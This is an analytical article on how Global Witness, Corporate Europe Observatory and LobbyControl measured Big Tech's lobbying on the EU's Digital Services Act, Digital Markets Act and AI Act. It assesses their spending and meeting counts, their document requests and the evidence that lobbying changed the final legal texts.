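# Global Witness on Big Tech lobbying over the EU's AI Act and digital rules

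## Global Witness, the three laws and its argument about lobbying

Global Witness is a London-based investigative and campaigning organisation, best known for its work on conflict diamonds, illegal logging and corruption. In 2021 it began tracking how Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google and Microsoft, the five companies it counts as "Big Tech", lobby the European Union. The EU was then negotiating two laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and had just started on a third law, the AI Act. Global Witness did most of its counts of lobbying in 2021 and 2022, before the platform laws were final. The figures on AI Act lobbying come mostly from two other groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and are easily confused with Global Witness's own.

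### Global Witness and its partners

Patrick Alley, Charmian Gooch and Simon Taylor founded the group in 1993, and all three were still board members in 2025, according to Global Witness' *Our people*. Their first campaign exposed the timber trade between Thai logging companies and the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian rebel movement. Skelton, a staff member, credits that campaign with contributing to the rebels' downfall in a thirtieth-anniversary timeline. Work on "blood diamonds" followed in 1998, and in 2020 the group reorganised around the climate crisis. Global Witness describes its method as finding the facts, exposing the story and changing the system. In practice, it has used undercover filming and leaked data, then pressed for new laws.

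The technology work also dates from 2020. According to the Council of Europe's short profile *Nienke Palstra*, Palstra helped set up the Digital Threats to Democracy campaign that year, after three years on money laundering and corruption at Global Witness and earlier work at Transparency International's EU office. She also led its dealings with the EU. A campaigner with that background would naturally look at who was meeting whom in Brussels. The climate turn gave Global Witness another motive, since staff writing in the development magazine D+C treat disinformation on social media as an obstacle to climate action. Lobbying seems to have been a fairly small part of the digital team's work. The International Anti-Corruption Conference's *Ava Lee*, a profile of the woman who built its investigations team, lists work on discrimination in Meta's advertising, incitement in Myanmar and Ethiopia,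 and election content on TikTok.

Global Witness tracked lobbying as part of People vs Big Tech, a network that twelve organisations started in June 2021 to press for a strong DSA. By the end of that year, 113 organisations from 23 of the 27 member states and the UK had signed its founding declaration, according to People vs Big Tech's *2021*. Members choose which actions to join and share a hashtag and visual identity. Global Witness's contribution was @EUTechWatch, an automated Twitter account that posted Big Tech's meetings with senior EU officials. People vs Big Tech's *Join the fight for a better digital future* describes the network as informal and leaderless, though it now has an executive director, Ava Lee.

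Corporate Europe Observatory, founded in 1997, researches and campaigns on corporate influence over EU policy in every sector, from pesticides to banking. LobbyControl, founded in 2005, does similar work in Germany and Brussels. The two often publish together and jointly run LobbyFacts, a searchable database of official EU lobbying data. Both have also signed the coalition's declaration, according to the member list in People vs Big Tech's *The People’s Declaration*.

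These overlaps make it easy to credit a figure to the wrong group. People vs Big Tech's *Automatic Eyes on Big Tech Lobby Meetings*, the coalition's announcement of the tracker, gives one statistic from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl and another from Global Witness. Global Witness calculated its figure from LobbyFacts, the other two groups' database. Agreement between the groups' totals is therefore weak confirmation, because they are probably all using the same official records.

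All of these groups want tighter rules for technology companies, and so do some of their funders. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are* states that the group refuses money from corporations and EU institutions. Its 2024 funders include Reset, whose declared goal is to stop Big Tech "profiting off public harm". LobbyControl's *About Us* reports an income of about €2.06 million for 2024, most of it from members and individual donors. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, has supported People vs Big Tech's website, and one of its vice presidents sat on Global Witness's board in 2025. None of this makes the groups' counts wrong, and anyone can check them against the official data. But campaigners treat technology money as a reason to suspect a think-tank, so they can hardly object to questions about their own funding.

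One critic, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published a mocking rewrite of one of the coalition's later manifestos. *Beyond Big Tech* (2024) describes the signatories as a "small, elite, ideologically homogenous group" from the English-speaking world. The charge of ideological uniformity is harder to dismiss than the one about language, which fits the coalition badly given where the signatories of its founding declaration came from.

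### The three laws

The DSA sets out what online services must do about illegal content, advertising and risks to the public. It covers every online intermediary that serves people in the EU, with duties that grow with a service's size and influence. Platforms may not use "dark patterns", designs that distort people's choices, and may not show a user advertising based on profiling when they know with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. According to the European Parliament's summary, very large platforms must also carry out a yearly analysis of the systemic risks they pose and act to reduce them. National regulators supervise most services, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest, as eucrim's *New EU rules for online platforms* explains. The Commission proposed the law on 15 December 2020. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national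 governments, agreed on it on 23 April 2022, and it entered into force on 16 November 2022.

The DMA addresses the market power of "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms stand between other businesses and their customers. A company qualifies if it has a large enough turnover, runs a core service such as an app store or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and has held that position for three years. Gatekeepers may not, for instance, favour their own services over rivals' or stop people from installing apps from other sources. The Commission alone enforces the law and can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences, according to the European Commission's *Digital Markets Act* (2022). The Commission proposed the DMA on the same day as the DSA. Negotiators reached agreement on 24 March 2022, and the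 law entered into force on 1 November 2022.

The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence mainly by the risk of each use. It bans some practices outright and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or access to welfare. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can be adapted to many tasks and were called "foundation models" during much of the negotiation. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council reached agreement in December 2023. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024 (Pingen, 2024, *Final Approval and Publication of the AI Act*), and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the original timetable in *Application of the AI Act*, a guide from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, the bans were to apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August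 2025, and the high-risk rules from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, reopened parts of the law.

### Where lobbyists can act

An EU law of this kind starts with a Commission draft. Officials hold consultations, take advice from "expert groups" of outsiders, and meet some of those who request meetings. A company that persuades them at this stage gains an advantage, because everyone else then argues from its preferred text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *25 years of CEO* (2022) describes a fight over expert groups in 2016, when the Commission closed an industry-dominated group on fracking after a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

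Since late 2014 the Commission has published a record of the meetings that Commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments hold with lobbyists. It extended this to other managers only on 1 January 2025, after all three laws were finished. The public record for those laws therefore leaves out meetings with the more junior officials who do much of the drafting.

The draft then goes to Parliament and the Council, which work on it at the same time. In Parliament, committees amend the text before the full chamber votes, and any member can table an amendment that a lobbyist has written. In 2013 Corporate Europe Observatory helped reveal that Louis Michel, a Belgian member, had put forward about 150 amendments drafted by industry lobbyists to weaken the EU's new data protection law.

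In the Council, civil servants and ministers from the 27 governments agree on a common position, so a company can also lobby in Berlin or Paris. This stage is harder to observe. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, governments' offices in Brussels now publish their lobby meetings during their turn in the Council's rotating presidency and in the year before it. For other periods, and for ministries at home, researchers often depend on formal requests for official records.

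The final stage is the trilogues, closed meetings in which negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over a single final text. They can be quick. According to European Sources Online, Parliament adopted its position on the DMA on 15 December 2021, and the negotiators reached a deal a little over three months later. The DSA took about as long, from 20 January to 23 April 2022. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the result, but they rarely reopen it, so concessions made in the trilogues tend to remain in the law. At the start of 2022, People vs Big Tech was worried about such concessions and planned to shift its attention to national governments.

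Campaigners also lobby, and at the same points as the companies. The coalition sent every member of Parliament a guide to Big Tech's lobbying, coordinated joint letters and organised a "Twitter storm" aimed at a committee before a vote. Both the coalition and LobbyControl appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that lobby its institutions. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?* counted 17,269 organisations in the register, 47% of them companies or business associations and 27% non-governmental organisations. Registrants supply their own figures, and LobbyFacts, which copies them, warns that it reproduces any mistakes in them.

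### The argument about lobbying

When Global Witness launched its tracker in 2021, it wrote that "lobbying is a legitimate part of the democratic process". It said that the companies have deep expertise, that the new laws would affect them directly and that they "should be consulted, and their views heard". It objected to the "sheer scale" of their lobbying and their "disproportionate access" compared with civil society groups, which it said raises questions about the integrity of policymaking. In announcing the same tracker, the coalition went further and said that Big Tech can "purchase" its access, a claim that needs stronger evidence.

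Reconstructed as four claims (the numbering is not Global Witness's own), the argument runs:

1. Big Tech spends far more on lobbying than the other interests with a stake in the same laws.
2. Big Tech gets more access to the people who write those laws.
3. The access changes the legal text in the companies' favour.
4. The changes harm the public.

An objection based on fair procedure could rest on the claim about access alone, because it may be wrong for one side to get most of the access, whatever the final law contains. Much of Global Witness's own wording expresses this kind of objection. The argument that lobbying weakened the rules and left people worse off needs all four claims.

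Comparing lobbying spending requires budgets that measure the same thing. LobbyFacts notes that since September 2021, non-commercial organisations have had to register their total annual budget, while other registrants declare what they spend on lobbying. Comparing the two figures makes the campaigners look richer than they are. Global Witness called its overview conservative because it counted the five companies and their biggest trade associations, but left out the think-tanks, law firms, consultancies and academics that take the companies' money. Including them would be contentious. SOMO, a Dutch research group that also belongs to the coalition, covers the dispute over think-tank funding in its investigation *Innovation or irrelevance*. In it, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think-tank with technology funders, rejects as "false" the suggestion that it would reach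 other conclusions without their support. SOMO replies that companies fund such groups because the analysis will, by and large, support their positions, which could be true even if the funding doesn't change the think-tank's conclusions.

The published meetings are some evidence of access, but a raw count needs a baseline. A law aimed at a handful of companies will produce many meetings with those companies under any fair system, and Global Witness itself says they should be heard. To show that their access is disproportionate, one would want to know who asked for meetings and was refused, and what officials discussed in the meetings they held. Global Witness planned to request records of each meeting to find out what was discussed. Linking access to lobbying spending needs separate evidence, since officials may meet Google for its expertise and might do so even if it spent half as much.

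The claim that lobbying changed the legal texts is the hardest to establish. Good evidence would include a draft, a company's written request, a meeting or exchange of documents, and then a new draft that matches the request. The Michel amendments come close to this for the tabling stage, but tabled amendments are often not adopted. Even the full sequence would not rule out that the change would have happened anyway, since a government may want lighter rules to protect its own companies. A leaked Google plan to undermine the DSA, which Global Witness cites, is good evidence of what the company intended but much weaker evidence of what it achieved. Campaigners were also trying to influence the law, and People vs Big Tech credits its own movement with some of the DSA's limits on targeted advertising.

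A change is not harmful just because a company asked for it, so harm has to be shown separately. Google and Facebook often presented their case as a defence of small businesses that rely on tracking-based advertising. Prettner, Al Ghussain and Palstra (2022) replied in *Don’t let Big Tech fool you*, a joint Amnesty International and Global Witness piece, that small businesses know the practice is harmful but have little alternative. Naomi Hirst, who led Global Witness's digital campaign, argued in Global Action Plan's *It’s time to ban surveillance advertising* that the business model itself damages children and democracy. If she is right, dropping a ban on such advertising would do real harm. The evidence for that has to come from research into advertising and its effects, because a count of lobbying meetings doesn't measure harm.

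## Spending and access: what the counts show

### The tracker and its document requests

Global Witness launched its Twitter tracker, @EUTechWatch, in autumn 2021. The account posted each upcoming meeting between a senior Commission official and a lobbyist for one of the five companies or one of their biggest trade associations. Global Witness then asked the Commission for the records through AsktheEU, a website where anyone can read the requests and replies. Its account there holds about 75 requests, and the latest reply dates from October 2022.

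The requests use a standard text that asks for every document connected with a particular meeting, including emails, minutes and the briefings officials wrote beforehand. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. In one of the first requests, *Access to documents request*, Hirst (2021) asked about Facebook's meeting with Anthony Whelan, an adviser to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. She received redacted minutes and a meeting request.

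Other requests went less smoothly. In October 2021, Hirst asked about a meeting between Facebook and Filomena Chirico, who worked for Internal Market Commissioner Thierry Breton. The Commission extended its deadline and then missed the new one. Hirst appealed on 6 December and received a reply eight days later. Hirst also appealed over a meeting between Chirico and Apple, but the public file shows no reply. When Hirst asked about a meeting between Apple and another official, Joan Canton, the Commission answered that it held no documents, so nobody seems to have kept notes. After Hirst appealed over Microsoft's meeting with the environment commissioner, Virginijus Sinkevičius, staff explained that they had sent the letter extending the deadline to the wrong address.

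The fullest document releases concern Google. On 17 November 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition and digital policy. Hirst obtained the meeting request, a redacted report of the meeting, and briefings on the DSA, cloud computing and EU–US trade cooperation. The file numbers skip from 2 to 4, so the Commission may have withheld one. On 30 March 2022 Google met von der Leyen, Breton and Vestager's office, which adds at least three meetings to any count. Palstra (2022), in *Access to documents request*, obtained the request for the von der Leyen meeting, a thank-you letter and some short notes. Palstra also got ten documents from Vestager's office, including briefings on the DSA and on liability for AI products. Palstra got one redacted note about an Amazon meeting with Whelan two weeks later.

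AsktheEU's status labels are a poor guide to how often the Commission failed to answer. The site marks Palstra's request about Breton and Google as long overdue, but the reply Palstra received on 15 July 2022 about Breton and Meta, which came with 13 attachments, covered four requests, including the one about Google. The label may also be wrong for Palstra's request about Meta and the office of the justice commissioner, since the department sent a reply under the same reference number that August. Global Witness also never recorded what it received about Breton's June 2022 meeting with Meta and Amazon, as the page for its *Access to documents request* (2022) shows, and it left 17 other recent replies unclassified.

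None of these 13 requests shows an outright refusal, though the Commission redacted most of the files. The documents are more useful than the meeting counts, because they show what officials prepared to discuss, and they suggest that the companies often asked for the meetings. They can't show which other groups asked for a meeting and didn't get one.

### Global Witness's totals

Using LobbyFacts, Global Witness estimated that the five companies and their biggest trade associations had spent around €150 million on EU lobbying since 2010. Their lobbyists had held around 1,000 meetings with senior Commission officials since November 2014, or "more than 2.8" a week. Almost 200 of those meetings had taken place since January 2020.

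The average is about right. November 2014 to early October 2021 is roughly 360 weeks, so 1,000 meetings comes to 2.8 a week. Global Witness added that Covid did not seem to have reduced the lobbying much, but by its own numbers meetings fell by roughly a quarter, from about 3 a week before 2020 to 2.2 a week afterwards (200 meetings in about 90 weeks). One would have expected a rise, since the Commission was drafting the DSA and DMA for much of 2020. The companies may have switched to calls and emails, or turned to Parliament and the Council once the proposals were out, but the published meetings don't show whether they did.

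Global Witness also cites a much larger spending figure, more than €97 million a year, which covers a different group of organisations from its figure of €150 million over a decade. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reached the larger figure by adding up the lobbying budgets of 612 companies, groups and associations that lobby on digital policy. The five Big Tech companies declared €22.75 million of that total, just under a quarter. Global Witness's €150 million works out at about €13 million a year for the five and their main associations, which is plausible if budgets were much smaller in the early 2010s.

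The €97 million that Bank and colleagues counted also includes spending by firms whose main business is energy, finance, defence or transport but which lobby on digital rules. Campaigners' claim that tech is the EU's biggest-spending lobby therefore depends partly on which sector these firms are assigned to. Three quarters of the companies on the list had budgets below €200,000.

### Spending and meetings since 2021

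Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have repeated the sector count every two years, and Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the series of figures. The two groups also compile a "lobby league" of companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives the tech total for one edition, and Pisonero Hernández's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026) gives it for the next. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) has an early figure for the five companies alone, and SOMO has a recent one.

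| Who the count covers | Declared spending per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lobbying for the digital industry | €97m (2021), €113m (2023), €151m (2025) | Agence Europe |
| Tech companies and associations declaring €1m or more | €67m (2025), €73m (2026) | Corporate Europe Observatory; Pisonero Hernández |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | €21m (2020), over €35m (2025) | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl; SOMO |

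The €73 million figure for 2026 is lower than the €151 million figure for 2025 because it leaves out hundreds of smaller spenders, not because tech lobbying halved.

The sector's total spending rose by 56% in four years, partly because the count included more groups. According to TechCentral.ie (2025), the latest count covers 733 groups, up from 612 in 2021. Average spending per group rose from about €158,000 to €206,000, or 30%, before adjusting for inflation. Some of the biggest spenders increased their budgets faster. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, put Meta's budget at €10 million and found that Amazon had added €4.2 million in two years.

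Other industries have also increased their lobbying spending. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) lists 173 companies and associations that together declare €381.75 million a year. According to Pisonero Hernández, tech spending in the league has grown by nearly 60% since 2020, about the same as energy (63%) and chemicals and agri-food (61%), and faster than banking (37%). On this measure, tech is the largest corporate lobby in Brussels, declaring about 10% more than banking, which declares €66.7 million.

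None of these totals includes the consumer and digital rights groups that oppose Big Tech, so they can't directly show whether Big Tech outspends its opponents on the same laws. It probably does, but the campaigners have compared tech's spending with other industries' much more carefully than with their own.

The meeting counts have also gone up, but a change in disclosure rules makes them hard to compare. In an undated briefing, LobbyControl counted 659 meetings between the ten largest digital companies and senior officials of von der Leyen's Commission since December 2019, or one every two working days. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. That is more than one Commission meeting per working day, about double the earlier rate. But by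 then the Commission had begun publishing the meetings of about 1,100 more officials. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) found 5,813 published meetings across all sectors in the new Commission's first months, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous mandate. The new rule alone could explain a doubling in recorded tech meetings.

### Where the counts err

The spending figures are too low for several reasons. Companies often declare their budgets as a range, and the 2025 count used the bottom of each range, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a news item on the study. The totals also miss much of what the companies pay to others. For example, SOMO found that Amazon commissioned two reports on the DMA from the consultancy Oxera. Oxera told SOMO that its work is "evidence-based analysis", not lobbying. If so, the cost does not belong in the register, though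 reports like these helped Amazon make its case. SOMO has also objected to undisclosed law firms, consultants and think tanks at the Commission's workshops on compliance with the DMA.

The older meeting counts are too low as well. If officials met lobbyists about as often in 2019 as in 2025, the old rules covered fewer than four in ten of the meetings that the new rules cover. Some contact goes unrecorded under both sets of rules. In September 2021 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank that Apple helps to fund, invited the justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner with Apple to discuss the EU's digital rules. SOMO reports that no notes exist, so a document request would have found none. The Atlantic Council confirmed the event and said it aimed to bring together policymakers, industry leaders and experts.

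Other features of the data push the totals up. Trade associations have many members besides the five companies, so counting an association's whole budget as Big Tech spending overstates the companies' share. If a company includes its membership fees in its own declaration, the same money can appear twice. A company's budget also covers all its EU lobbying, including on tax or trade. The figures are probably still too low overall, but Global Witness's description of its overview as "conservative" is less obviously right for the trade association figures.

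Correcting all of these errors would improve the estimate of the lobby's size but provide little evidence of its influence, since even a fair process would include many meetings with the companies a law regulates. A company can also spend more because it is losing. Meta and Amazon kept increasing their budgets after the EU had passed both platform laws, which would be surprising if their earlier spending had got them what they wanted. Many of the meetings were about other subjects. The environment department's unit for sustainable products handled the request about Microsoft's meeting with Sinkevičius, so that meeting probably had little to do with the DSA.

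The evidence of unequal access is stronger. Bank and colleagues counted more than 270 Commission meetings on the DSA and DMA, 75% of them with industry lobbyists. This count excludes meetings on unrelated subjects, but industry was divided. Small businesses joined campaigners in complaining that the DMA proposal did too little to make large platforms work with rival services. Across all policy areas, Kergueno found that only 16% of the new Commission's meetings were with civil society, and that only three of the 20 organisations with the most meetings were NGOs. He adds that "access does not equal legislative impact".

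### Closed negotiations and alleged front groups

On 1 March 2022, during the trilogues on both platform laws, more than 40 civil society groups and trade unions, including Global Witness, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, wrote to the negotiators to ask for more openness. Mittermaier (2022) published the text as *Open letter* for Transparency International EU. The signatories asked Parliament and the Council for a list of the documents tabled in the talks, an up-to-date calendar with summary agendas, and regular publication of the "four-column document", the working table that sets the institutions' positions beside the compromise text.

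The groups had some legal support. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court held that such tables are legislative documents and that citizens must be able to follow the process in detail. Parliament and the Council had published an empty four-column document for the DMA in early February 2022 and described it as the latest version, but leaks showed that newer ones existed. The groups argued that secrecy widens the advantage of well-resourced companies. That seems right, since a firm with a large Brussels office is better placed to find out what is being negotiated, although the leaks gave campaigners some information too. The negotiators settled the DMA about three weeks later.

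In the other dispute, three social-democrat members of Parliament, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, complained to the Transparency Register in October 2022 that Google, Amazon and Meta had used front groups to lobby on the DSA and DMA. Schaldemose had been Parliament's lead negotiator on the DSA. The three had already written to Parliament's president that year to ask for an investigation, according to Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament*. In TechCrunch's *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, Lomas (2022) counted nine complaints. The complaints followed an April 2022 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Witness. They also named two trade associations, CCIA and IAB Europe, and three groups that claim to speak for small firms: Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council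 (3C). The members wanted Parliament to withdraw the three companies' access if the register upheld the complaints.

Tang argued that companies on the register promise not to obstruct it, and that having another organisation lobby for them is obstruction. Google denied breaking the rules and said it lists its partnership with 3C in its own register entry. Amazon also denied breaking them, saying it had not asked 3C to lobby on any European law and did not work with the group in Europe. All five groups denied wrongdoing, and Meta had not responded when Lomas published.

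3C shows how a group can be on the register and still be hard to trace. Its entry named no members, so a politician checking it would not have found Google, even though Google's own entry mentioned 3C. The more serious allegation is that 3C sent members of Parliament voting recommendations in the name of small firms, most of which did not remember signing when journalists contacted them, according to SOMO. SOMO also reports that a lobbying company ran 3C and that Google funded its EU work. 3C replied that it discloses the partnership on its website and helps small businesses engage with policymakers. That disclosure at least partly answers Tang's complaint, but it doesn't explain why most of the firms did not remember signing.

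3C's director told Lomas that the register had opened an inquiry in March 2022 and closed it on 2 June, satisfied that the group's entry was accurate. By then 3C had declared that it was no longer lobbying on EU policy. That inquiry came before the October complaints, and neither the register nor the three members appear to have published an outcome for those complaints.

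## Whether lobbying changed the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act

### The April 2022 report

On 23 April 2022, the day negotiators settled the DSA, Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Witness published a report on the companies' last attempts to change it. The report quotes what lobbyists asked for, which the meeting counts do not show. It draws on Google's exchanges with Sweden's Ministry of Infrastructure, Spotify's messages to national governments, and notes of discussions inside the Council. The companies had good reason to approach governments at this stage, because the Council's position was closer to theirs than Parliament's was on the most contested points.

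Spotify, which is not one of the five Big Tech companies, was concerned about the rules for recommender systems, the software that ranks what appears in a user's feed. Parliament wanted platforms to publish detailed lists of the parameters behind their rankings. Just before Parliament's vote in January 2022, Spotify asked governments for "flexibility" on transparency and on users' right to switch off personalisation. It sent more detailed objections a few days later. In March it wrote again to support "the latest compromise proposals" and a clarification protecting trade secrets, so it evidently knew the contents of working documents that civil society groups were still asking the negotiators to publish.

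Google opposed a requirement to make the ranking parameters and the off switch accessible from the content itself. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in 2022. *Platform lobbying*, an academic study of the DSA negotiations by Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024), treats that meeting as part of the industry's effort to influence key governments during the trilogues.

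### Access to platform data

The dispute over data access is the best-documented case. In 2021 Facebook cut off two outside projects that studied its advertising and rankings, one by New York University's Ad Observatory and one by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. The Commission's draft DSA would have made very large platforms give data only to "vetted" researchers at academic institutions, so AlgorithmWatch would have remained shut out. The draft also let companies invoke trade secrets to withhold data.

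In November 2021, civil society groups and academics asked members of Parliament to let vetted public interest groups and journalists access platform data, and to delete the trade secrets exemption. Parliament's text, adopted in January 2022, included the groups but not the journalists. It dropped the exemption, though some mentions of trade secrets remained. The Council's position, adopted in November 2021, kept the Commission's proposal to limit access to academics.

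Google then raised the matter with the Swedish ministry, questioning whether non-profits should qualify at all. In a follow-up email, it called them "a category so broad it puts user data and privacy and confidentiality" at risk. It also asked for the power to block particular vetted researchers and urged governments to keep to the Council's text.

There is a stronger case for Google's position than the one in its email. Users have not agreed to have their data handed over, and nobody can undo a leak. A university usually has an ethics board and staff who know data protection law, while a small campaign group may have neither. Spammers and competitors would like to know how a ranking system works. Preparing data for many applicants also costs money, and some will be openly hostile to the company. Vetting addresses some of these concerns, since it can exclude groups that can't keep data secure.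 But privacy doesn't justify a company veto over individual researchers, which would have let Google choose who studied it. Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Witness overstate their case when they write that Google's suggestions would make outside scrutiny "nearly impossible", since academics would still have had access.

The Council notes show that several governments had similar worries. Luxembourg, Spain and Lithuania expressed concern about letting in civil society groups, and Finland, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland were uneasy about losing the trade secrets exemption. Sweden, the government Google had written to, is in neither group.

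The final law lets vetted civil society organisations apply for data, so Google lost on the point it had pressed hardest, even though the Council had initially sided with it. Companies can still invoke trade secrets, which suited them, but that exemption was already in the Commission's first draft and four governments wanted something like it. Lobbying may have helped to save the exemption, but this is hard to establish because the clause could have survived unchanged without it.

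In practice, researchers' access depends on the kind of data. NetLab UFRJ's *YouTube*, an assessment by a Brazilian research lab, finds that researchers in the EU can query advertising data through BigQuery, Google's database service. They can also browse ads in the company's Ads Transparency Center, but can't export them. In the UK, the BigQuery data and the export function cover only political ads. EU researchers can therefore get more advertising data than British ones, but these records of published ads are much less sensitive than the internal ranking data that Google wanted to keep from non-profits.

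### Surveillance advertising

Campaigners' demands on advertising went further, and a smaller share of them was met. In 2020 Parliament asked the Commission to assess a phase-out of tracking-based advertising leading to a ban, but the Commission's draft put no limit on such advertising. Bailly (2024), in *Public Affairs Strategy of Google under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, follows the issue from draft to draft. In 2021 Schaldemose, Parliament's lead negotiator, proposed that users should get targeted ads only if they turned them on. Bailly calls this a "complete ban", which is too strong for an opt-in rule and makes the later retreat look bigger than it was. Some left-wing members did propose a ban, in an amendment that would have allowed only contextual advertising, which relies on information such as keywords and a user's approximate region.

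Parliament's lead committee reached its compromise in December 2021 without a ban on surveillance ads. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU's push to ban surveillance ads* (2022) attributes this to corporate lobbying, citing sources inside Parliament. It counts 613 lobbying encounters on the DSA in the meeting logs that members publish, and concludes that Big Tech firms "easily dominated". But Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had only 66 of those encounters, or about 11%, and the three trade associations it lists had another 20. Many members don't log their meetings, so the true share could be higher or lower.

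An adviser to a left-wing group told Bailly that Parliament never had a majority for banning targeted advertising or regulating it strictly. If that is right, the lobbyists did not defeat a ban in committee that had majority support, though they may have helped prevent a majority from forming.

The full Parliament voted in January 2022 to outlaw targeting based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, and on the data of minors. People vs Big Tech's *DSA Reactive* (2022) adds that platforms would have had to give fair access to users who turned targeted ads off. Publicly, a Google spokesman quoted in The Markup's *Is Momentum Shifting Toward a Ban on Behavioral Advertising* (2022) said that the company supported the DSA and would study the text. But Google told Swedish officials, according to their record quoted by Bailly, that the DSA was the wrong place to restrict targeted advertising.

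On 31 March the negotiators agreed on both limits "in principle", according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 4 April 2022* (2022). An advertising newsletter from WKO, the Austrian economic chamber, describes a draft from that April that would have barred platforms from sending targeted ads when they had "doubts" about a user's age. The final law applies the ban only when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, so it no longer covers uncertain cases. This helps companies that sell advertising, but there is also a privacy argument for it, since a platform that had to resolve every doubt would want to collect proof of age from everyone.

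The sensitive-data clause also changed. Parliament's version prohibited techniques that "process, reveal or infer" such data for advertising, while the final law prohibits ads based on "profiling" that uses it. Another left-wing adviser told Bailly that Google got this wording in at the very end of the last negotiation, and thought it had done so through "the Swedish colleagues in the Council". In the adviser's view, the wording suited a less intrusive system that Google was developing and would make things harder for Facebook.

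This is the most specific allegation of influence on either law, but it rests on the memory of one anonymous person, who was unsure about the Swedish part. *Brussels takes on Big Tech*, Global Witness' verdict on the finished DSA, also describes a last-minute switch to "profiling", which supports the timing but not the claim about who wrote the words. Bailly rates the final law as "light regulation", but he counts only the rule on minors. The sensitive-data ban makes the result somewhat better for the campaigners than his rating implies.

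### Who speaks for small businesses

The companies' main argument against these limits was that small businesses would suffer. The argument has some merit, because a firm with a small budget and an unusual product can't afford to advertise to everyone, and tracking helps it find the few people who might buy. SOMO reports that Copenhagen Economics, in a study Google paid for, estimated that DSA provisions reducing personalised ads could cost the EU €76 billion to €106 billion a year in GDP. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think-tank, estimated the cost of the new rules at €85 billion in another Google-funded study, published before the Commission had released any proposals. According to Gorwa and colleagues, Facebook spent almost €7 million on newspaper ads in Germany about the new laws in the first nine months of 2021, including about €2.5 million on ads about small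 businesses' reliance on its pages.

Amnesty International and Global Witness commissioned YouGov to survey 617 leaders of small and medium-sized firms in France and Germany, and published the results in the week of Parliament's vote. Prettner and colleagues report that three quarters said tracking-based ads undermine privacy and other human rights, and that almost eight in ten wanted stricter rules on how large platforms use personal data for advertising. According to Amnesty International, 69% were uncomfortable with Facebook's and Google's influence but felt they had to advertise with them.

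For the French results in *Tracking-based advertising* (2022), YouGov questioned 306 people online between 4 and 7 January 2022, 210 of whom ran firms with fewer than ten employees. Only a third used tracking-based ads frequently, while 36% never did. Frequent users were also the least troubled by them. Half said their customers would be comfortable with ads that used the customers' race or ethnicity, compared with 16% of those who never used tracking-based ads. Respondents had first read a definition that included the phrase "monitoring people on-and offline", which may have made some of them more critical.

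The survey weakens the companies' claim to speak for small firms. It doesn't test the claim that a ban would cost those firms money, because YouGov asked for opinions and did not measure sales. A shop owner can dislike tracking, want stricter rules and still lose customers when those rules take effect. The frequent users have the most to lose, but they are a minority of the French sample.

Both sides had paid for their evidence and had business allies. Center for Data Innovation's *The Political and Corporate Interests Behind the Push to Ban Targeted Ads* (2021) points out that European Digital Rights, a leading campaigner for a ban on targeted ads, took money from the search engine DuckDuckGo and Kobler, a Norwegian seller of contextual ads. Kobler would presumably have gained from a ban on its competitors' product. The Center is itself part of a think-tank that large technology companies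 support.

It is unclear whether the small-business argument changed votes. One of Bailly's left-wing interviewees said that parties from the conservatives to the far right repeated it without questioning it. The only right-wing adviser he interviewed replied that protecting small firms had always been his group's priority, and he doubted Google's campaign had made much difference.

### The Digital Markets Act

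The evidence for influence on the DMA is weaker. SOMO names two concessions. First, Apple lobbied for exceptions to the rule on opening up app stores. The final law includes some, but governments could have had their own reasons for them, such as phone security. The second is the removal of structural separation (an order to split up a company's businesses) as a possible remedy, which SOMO calls a key Google demand. But Article 18 of the final law still lets the Commission impose structural remedies on a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules.

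Bailly summarises a 2022 article by Tarrant and Cowen that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to SOMO's. They argue that the companies failed to weaken the Commission's draft and changed little in Parliament, because officials distrusted them and few other groups wanted to ally with them. They also argue that the Commission met the companies so often partly to learn how to regulate them. Both accounts could be right about app stores if Apple won its exceptions after Parliament had voted.

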